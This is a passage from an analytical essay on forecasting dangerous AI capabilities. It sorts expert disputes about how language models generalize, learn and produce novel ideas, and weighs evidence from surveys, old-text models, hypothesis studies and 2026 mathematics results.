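The two surveys show how much weight people had put on the written test. In the first, the median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the written test. AI had matched them by the time of the second survey, yet the median forecast for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. So the first group raised its estimate fivefold for a written test result, while the second raised its estimate only about twofold for a fivefold gain in laboratory success. Some of the difference may be because the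 groups consisted of different people, but the first group had probably assumed that test results would carry over well to real-world ability.

Forecasts of OpenAI's biological risk level went wrong in a different way. Under the company's framework then, a model could reach High either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that truly novel threats would be too hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model needed to meet only one condition, and in Epoch AI's view GPT-5.2 seems to have met the other. As with the three routes to a skill, doubts about one way to reach the threshold are weak evidence about the total probability if another way is open. The outcome also depended on how OpenAI classified its models, so it doesn't show how much they helped novices in practice.

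#### Mathematics and the faster trend

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. If the odds of solving a problem double at a steady rate, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 40% to 57%. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will see the early gains as trivial and be surprised by the later ones.

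Both are errors about the pace of progress on a familiar kind of task. Forecasts of the METR time horizon had the same kind of error. Most forecasters expected it to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and Todd expected 6. Todd says correcting the two mistakes made later forecasts more accurate.

The forecasts about open mathematics problems may be the clearest case of underestimated transfer. Todd put only a 7% chance on AI solving such a problem by December 2027, partly from expecting a large gap between solving hard exercises with known answers and having new ideas. The gap turned out to be small. But nobody outside the companies can tell whether skill carried over from exercises to research or developers had begun training on research problems. Faster progress on mathematics in general could also explain the error, since the forecasts in the 2024 survey of researchers would have been far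 too slow under almost any explanation.

Nearly all these questions concern tasks that developers wanted their models to do well, so the outcomes test assumptions about trends, elicitation and real conditions much better than assumptions about transfer. A forecaster who had set g to zero would have lost little accuracy on most of them. We won't know whether setting g to zero is also safe for skills that nobody is training until someone makes dated forecasts about such skills and scores them.

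## Sorting expert disputes by the sense of generalization in question

Experts who disagree about how well models generalize are often answering different questions. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) proposes that language models extrapolate from their training data, guided by the prompt. If so, the same model can look like a parrot on a task that closely resembles the data and like an advanced reasoner on a task where the data make the right extrapolation clear. Two people who try it on different tasks can then form opposite opinions, each supported by good examples.

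To find out whether such people really disagree, a forecaster can ask each of them four questions:

1. Which sense of generalization do you mean?
2. Compared with whom?
3. After how much training, and does pretraining count?
4. What result would change your mind?

If their answers to the first three differ, both may be right. If those answers match, the fourth should produce a test whose result they predict differently. The forecaster then has to ask whether settling the dispute would change a dangerous-capability forecast. For two experts, A and B, who disagree only about the chance of transfer, g, the formula from the previous section gives

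difference in forecast = (g_A − g_B) · (1 − t)(1 − a) · c · w

If A puts g at 0.7 and B puts it at 0.1, their forecasts for a cyberattack differ by about one percentage point under the illustrative values used earlier (t = 0.9, a = 0.5, c = 0.8, w = 0.5). They would differ by 12 points if no developer trained on the skill (t = 0). The disputes over Mythos Preview's cyber skill and over how models in *The Illusion of Thinking* performed without tools therefore hardly matter to a cyber forecast.

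### How fast models learn

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 podcast interview (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that models pass very hard tests and still make strange mistakes. For example, a model told to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told to fix the second.

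Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does very well, and Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Models are like the first student but with even more practice, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. Sutskever also suspects that developers take ideas for training tasks from the tests they want their models to do well on, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

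Patel split the claim into two parts: models need far more data than people do, and they are harder to teach. A mentor can pass on a way of doing research by talking and showing code, while developers have to build tasks with checkable rewards to teach a model. Sutskever gave the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours and can sense how badly it is going without being given a score. Evolution may explain some of that, since our ancestors needed to see and move, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to easily explain why people learn them so well. Sutskever therefore thinks people may have a better learning method.

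Both parts of the claim are about few-shot adaptation, with training defined as everything the learner has ever taken in. Under that definition, the part about data is hard to dispute. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 160 million words by the age of 15. *Introducing talkie* reports that talkie, a small language model, was trained on 260 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much text.

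Chollet's measure of intelligence also counts earlier knowledge and practice, so he and Sutskever are making much the same comparison. People who think models learn quickly usually count only the experience a model needs once it starts a new task, and can point to how few moves OpenAI's Astra needed to learn new games.

Forecasters mostly need the count that starts after training, because anyone who misuses a model gets it already trained. The full count, which includes training, matters mainly where training material is scarce.

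Sutskever thinks AI's poor learning can probably be fixed, since people show that better learning is possible, although human neurons may do more computing than we think. A company that found the fix could build what he calls a superintelligent 15-year-old, which knows little but can learn any job. The fix would raise a, the chance of learning a skill from examples, for every danger at once. In the earlier biological example, raising a from 0.4 to 0.9 lifts the forecast only from 7% to 9%, because combining the steps and working in a real laboratory remain the obstacles. But a system that learned that well would probably get better at both, so the true change could be much larger.

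### Learning on the job or training in advance

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, supports the complaint about learning by pointing to what AI companies buy. They pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. This would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job, since people don't rehearse every program they might ever need. Patel infers that human-like learning is not close. Robotics supports the same conclusion. People can quickly learn to do useful work by remote control with today's robots, so the hardware is good enough and what's missing is a good learner.

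One anecdote from the essay illustrates most of the dispute. A biologist at a dinner said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied, "we could easily train for that". Patel thinks this misses that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build "schleppy training loops for every small part of their job". Many such loops would be needed, since laboratories prepare slides differently and the biologist's small tasks change from day to day.

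A little arithmetic shows how both of them can be right. Suppose adding a skill to a model's training costs C, and supplying it separately in each place that needs it, with examples, instructions and human checking, costs c. If N places need the skill, training in advance is cheaper when

N > C / c

If C is $1 million and c is $5,000, training pays once more than 200 places need the skill. Millions of people use the same browsers, so developers train models to use them, and Patel agrees that this makes sense. The AI researcher was thinking about how small C is, but the biologist's problem is that N is 1, since only one laboratory prepares slides in exactly the biologist's way.

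Forecasters can use the same comparison to sort dangers. A popular operating system runs in many places, so anyone who wants to attack it with a model has good reason to train one specifically for that. A payment system that a company built for itself exists in only one place, and a model attacking it has to learn how it works after getting in. A forecaster who accepts everything Patel says should still expect models to become very good at attacking widely used software.

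People who expect fast progress also argue, as Patel reports, that developers don't need to train models on every job if they can train a superhuman AI researcher, because many copies of it could then work out how to make models learn like people. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover the algorithm for learning. But people can build systems with abilities they lack themselves, as mediocre chess players did when they wrote programs that beat world champions. Patel also replies that companies teach models to make consultants' slides, which an AI researcher wouldn't need to do. This is weak evidence against the argument, since companies also want customers in the meantime.

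#### What they still disagree about

Once experts specify which sense of generalization they mean, their remaining disagreement is about tasks that nobody can score automatically or practise in bulk, such as choosing a research question, judging whether a plan is going wrong, or working in an unfamiliar organization for months. Optimists expect varied training on checkable tasks to produce a general skill at learning that would extend to these tasks, while sceptics expect the benefits of such training to extend only to tasks similar to those used in training. According to Patel's summary in *Richard Sutton*, Sutton, a reinforcement-learning pioneer, believes that no amount of scaling will enable language models to learn on the job, and that this will take a new architecture.

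The evidence so far is mixed. METR found in November 2026 that models were weaker on judgement than on tasks with automatic scoring. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, tried the newest models on unsolved problems in history, such as decoding seventeenth-century letters. Breen thinks they do best when experts have already identified the problem, the sources are digitized and, above all, someone can clearly prove or disprove a solution. That favours the sceptics, but Breen also thinks historians working with these models could now make many advances, which was not true a year earlier.

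A better test would follow several generations of models on tasks that can't be scored automatically. Experts could give each model a few worked examples of a task such as reviewing a research plan, then grade its next reviews without knowing which model wrote them. The optimists would expect newer models to need fewer examples, even if developers had added only automatically scored tasks to their training. If newer models needed just as many examples, the sceptics would have the better case. It would be hard to find a kind of review that no developer has started to train on.

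Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning (learning that continues after a model is deployed), and thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also expects AI that can do nearly all knowledge work within a decade or two. The dispute matters most for forecasts of automated AI research, where a slower path to good judgement would lower c, the chance that the steps combine.

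### Three kinds of novelty

Experts also argue about whether models can come up with anything new, and "new" has at least three meanings here.

A new result is something true or useful that nobody had found before, even if familiar methods led to it. For example, a previously unknown software flaw is a new result even if it is of a common type. A new combination joins known ideas in a way nobody had tried. A new concept adds an idea that people could not express in the terms they already had, such as Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in packets.

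In-distribution generalization can be enough for a new result, while a new combination needs compositional generalization. A new concept requires extreme out-of-distribution transfer, because no training data contain it. The boundaries are blurred, and outsiders have trouble placing any one achievement. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that nobody can verify claims of novelty while developers keep training data closed and unsearchable. This is a serious problem for claims that an idea is new to the model, but it matters less for a solution to a famous open problem. The full solution was presumably not in anyone's data, though most of its ingredients may have been.

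### Sutton on imitation and discovery

In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a June 2026 speech on AI in science, Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning, argued that generative AI can produce output that is novel and output that is good, "but not at the same time". He attributed good output to the people whose work the model imitates, and novel output, which we usually call hallucination, to the random choices the model makes as it writes.

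Sutton defines discovery as trying many things (variation), seeing which work (evaluation) and keeping the best (selective retention). Evolution and science both work this way. A model that has only learned to imitate examples can vary its output but cannot evaluate it, so "the novelty flickers into existence" and is lost.

Sutton limits this claim to systems that learn only from examples, so he is not predicting that language models will never discover anything. He names AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code among the systems that have found things both novel and good, and says that developers have extended some language models beyond imitation. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real* points out that nobody knows how far this extends beyond games, programming and other clearly testable tasks. A discovery by a model trained on checkable tasks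 is consistent with Sutton's claim, because such a model learns from more than examples.

The speech is still useful to a forecaster because it draws attention to the quality of the check. Suppose a fraction s of a model's ideas are good, a check accepts every good idea, and it also accepts a fraction f of the bad ones. The share of accepted ideas that are good is then

s / (s + (1 − s) · f)

| Share of bad ideas accepted (f) | Share of accepted ideas that are good, if 1 in 1,000 is good |
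|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

If one in a thousand of a model's ideas is good, 3,000 independent tries give it a 95% chance of producing a good one, which a perfect check would then identify. If the check wrongly accepts 1% of bad ideas, about ten bad ideas pass for every good one. Mathematicians have nearly perfect checks, which are programs that verify proofs line by line. Cyberattackers often have nearly perfect checks too, but biologists rarely do. Sutton's account therefore gives a reason to expect machine discoveries in cyber before biology.

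### Zahavy on Einstein's leap

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Induction finds a rule from many cases, and deduction applies a rule to a case. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. In Zahavy's view, language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are structurally incapable of the kind of abduction that produces new physics.

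The example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Before Einstein, Newton's theory had almost no known errors. Experiments had shown to within one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on. The one anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, had led astronomers to suspect a hidden planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had almost nothing to correct. Einstein began instead by imagining someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same. Zahavy thinks models will need simulated worlds to act in before they can do anything similar.

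Zahavy concedes that a modern language model given Einstein's 1915 assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and that it might also notice that two existing theories contradict each other. Zahavy tailors the proposal to the physical sciences and maintains that mathematics needs its own kind of leap.

Critics have mostly attacked the link to physical experience. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point out that Planck reached E = hν without imagining any bodily sensation. They don't conclude that models can make such leaps, because they suspect that models lack something deeper, a physical mechanism that makes errors consequential enough to force a change of mind.

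Another difficulty is that Zahavy describes ARC-AGI puzzles as abduction, because they give too few examples for induction, yet models now solve nearly all of them. Models can therefore perform at least that part of the leap, unless heavy practice has made solving the puzzles more like induction.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the leap into four steps and tests two. Several models could abandon their usual answer when the stated constraints ruled it out. But the researchers supplied those constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out his own. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit debated because laboratory work has confirmed predictions from hypotheses generated by the AI system Co-Scientist. Zahavy's claim is about new concepts, though, and a confirmed hypothesis can be just a new result or a new combination of existing ideas.

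The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that intelligence belongs to groups, and that scientists at the frontier have to agree on new terms and on what counts as data. In the 1980s, a program called BACON seemed to rediscover Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but people had given it data that already fitted those laws. Collins accepts that computers can find things no human could in closed domains, where the entities and rules are settled. Zahavy compares a model with one physicist, while Collins compares it with a community, so a brilliant idea from a single model might persuade Zahavy but not Collins.

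### Models that have read only old texts

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence in February 2026. The test is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity. By artificial general intelligence, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

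A model could pass Hassabis's test without refuting Zahavy, because the 1911 cutoff lets it read about the leap that Zahavy considers the main obstacle, Einstein's idea that acceleration mimics gravity. Einstein had this idea in 1907 and had published it by 1911. The model would still have to connect gravity with curved space, which Einstein did from 1912 onwards, and find the equations of general relativity. A 1906 cutoff would be a fairer test of Zahavy's claim.

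Several people have built such models, including Michael Hla, who trained Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* gives its size as 3.3 billion parameters and its training text as about 22 billion tokens. Zhang (2026) describes the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in *Nature*. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea, but it mostly failed, producing plausible physical language without connecting the phenomena.

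Hla also gave the model the elevator thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity, so the model failed even with part of the leap done for it. This suggests that it was too weak at physics in general, and is only weak evidence about whether leaps are a special obstacle. A larger model might do much better, but far less text survives from before 1900 than from after, which limits how large a model researchers can train well.

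In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on text from before 1931. They call such models "contamination-free by construction", which is true only if every document is dated correctly. Zhang reports that the team found the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, evidently because misdated and badly digitized sources had let later knowledge in. Researchers would need to search carefully for leaks before counting any apparent discovery by such a model.

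The most useful result for forecasting came from a more modest test. Levine and colleagues showed talkie a few short Python programs and asked it to write others, with 100 tries at each problem. It wrote some correct ones, although its training text hardly mentioned digital computers. This is few-shot adaptation in a domain almost certainly missing from training. A capable modern model could presumably learn much more from a few examples in a field its developer had left out of the training data.

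#### The planetary-motion experiment

In July 2026, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues tested whether an AI model for orbital mechanics could recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits. As Zhang describes it, they gave the model data from many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law. The model learned something about the orbits, but it arrived at different laws of gravity for different systems, each with its own errors.

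Such a model may predict familiar systems well but fail on an unfamiliar one, because it has no single law to carry over. The experiment is therefore evidence about out-of-distribution transfer, and a reason for forecasters not to take accurate predictions as proof of understanding. It is less relevant to Zahavy's claim, since the data contained the pattern and the model only had to find it. The experiment also tested a specialized model, whereas a general-purpose model that could write programs might solve the problem differently, by proposing a formula and checking it against every system.

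### What scientists thought of the models' ideas

The largest study of AI-generated hypotheses, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested judgement as well as novelty. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, papers posted before peer review, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, had 26 models propose hypotheses without seeing the paper's own, and invited the preprints' authors to rate the models' hypotheses. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings, covering 25,139 hypotheses.

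The models rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Scientists did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed such a hypothesis, no model did. This matters for discovery because finding that an effect is missing can show where a theory stops working. But the reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as the scientists', which is evidence against the view that models only repeat the most common idea.

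Models did worse as judges. Their ratings never had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists', and they placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. They also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors'. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.3 out of 9 and the authors' 6.2. A judge like this accepts most bad ideas, so it would be close to the bottom row of the table above.

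But Bao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' preferences. It beat the best existing judge models by up to 27% and agreed with the scientists more than reviewers agree with one another. This kind of training can therefore supply part of the evaluation that Sutton says imitators lack. The model learned the taste of these scientists, who preferred ideas that seemed likely to be true over novel ones.

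The survey measured opinions, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were correct. The models came from the generation of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Mullainathan considered it a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching through cases. The proof also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, so it falls somewhere between a new combination and a new concept.

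In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed δ > 0, every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. The refutation means that the exponent can grow more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's result came with a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of another refutation without human input.

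Many published results had taken the hypothesis as a premise, so a system that could only restate the views in its training data would have been unlikely to overturn it. The refutation is clearly a new result. Experts simplified it quickly, which suggests they could follow it using concepts they already had. If so, it was probably a new combination too. This result and the Erdős result are both refutations, even though Bao and colleagues found that models seldom reject claims. This may be because mathematicians had already stated the claims, so the AI had to determine whether they were true without first having to identify them as doubtful.

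None of this refutes Sutton, Zahavy or Collins. Sutton expects discoveries where a system can check its work. Zahavy thinks models can reason from premises that people supply, and mathematicians had supplied both the definitions and the question. Collins allows for discoveries in closed domains, and wrote just after OpenAI reported solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) adds that new mathematics can arise in several ways, and that none of induction, deduction and abduction accounts for it alone.

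All three positions are compatible with AI overturning a central assumption of computer science. A forecaster who finds them convincing still has no reason to feel safe from equally surprising results in cybersecurity, where checking is also easy and people have also defined the systems and the goals.

### Which kind of novelty the dangers need

Most dangers in current forecasts don't require new concepts, and some don't require anything new. For example, a novice trying to make a known pathogen needs good advice about existing methods, and an intruder can break into many networks using published flaws.

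OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber requires more, but a zero-day exploit needs only a new result, and a "novel" strategy may need only a new combination. An expert trying to develop a novel biological threat would need at least a new result. Slow, unreliable checking is a better reason for doubt in that case than any general limit on creativity.

Automated AI research is the hardest case to sort. Developers have made much of their progress through many small improvements, and a model that finds more of them would speed up research without inventing a concept. But AI may have to invent a concept to discover a way to learn like a person. Zahavy's argument could justify a lower probability for that discovery, though researchers can at least test a proposed learning method by training a model with it.

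A danger that nobody has thought of might seem to need a new concept as well, but a new combination could be enough.

| Disputants | Sense meant | Best evidence | Consequence for forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Chollet, against people impressed by how fast models learn new tasks | Few-shot adaptation; the first two count all earlier training and the others don't | Models need about a thousand times as much text as a person, but trained models learn new games in few moves | Use the later count for misuse of a finished model, and the full count where practice material is scarce |
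| Patel, against people who would train for each valuable task | Few-shot adaptation on the job, against in-distribution generalization after training | Companies keep buying training environments, but scores keep rising on the tasks they train for | Small for attacks on common software; large for AI research and one-of-a-kind systems |
| Sutton, against people who expect discoveries from imitation alone | Out-of-distribution transfer without any check on the output | Untrained model judges accept nearly every idea, while systems with exact checks make discoveries | Expect discoveries first where checking is cheap and exact, as in cyber |
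| Zahavy, against critics such as Balani and Panda | Out-of-distribution transfer far enough to produce a new concept | Newton's theory had almost no errors to learn from, but Planck needed no bodily experience | Matters only if the danger needs a new concept |
| Collins, against people who expect AI scientists | New concepts, compared with a scientific community | BACON worked on data that people had already cleaned | Little for dangers in closed, well-defined domains |
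| Hassabis, who proposes a test and leaves the result open | Out-of-distribution transfer from knowledge up to 1911 | Small models trained on old texts mostly failed at physics, and one had learned of later events | Almost none until someone tests a much stronger model without leaks |
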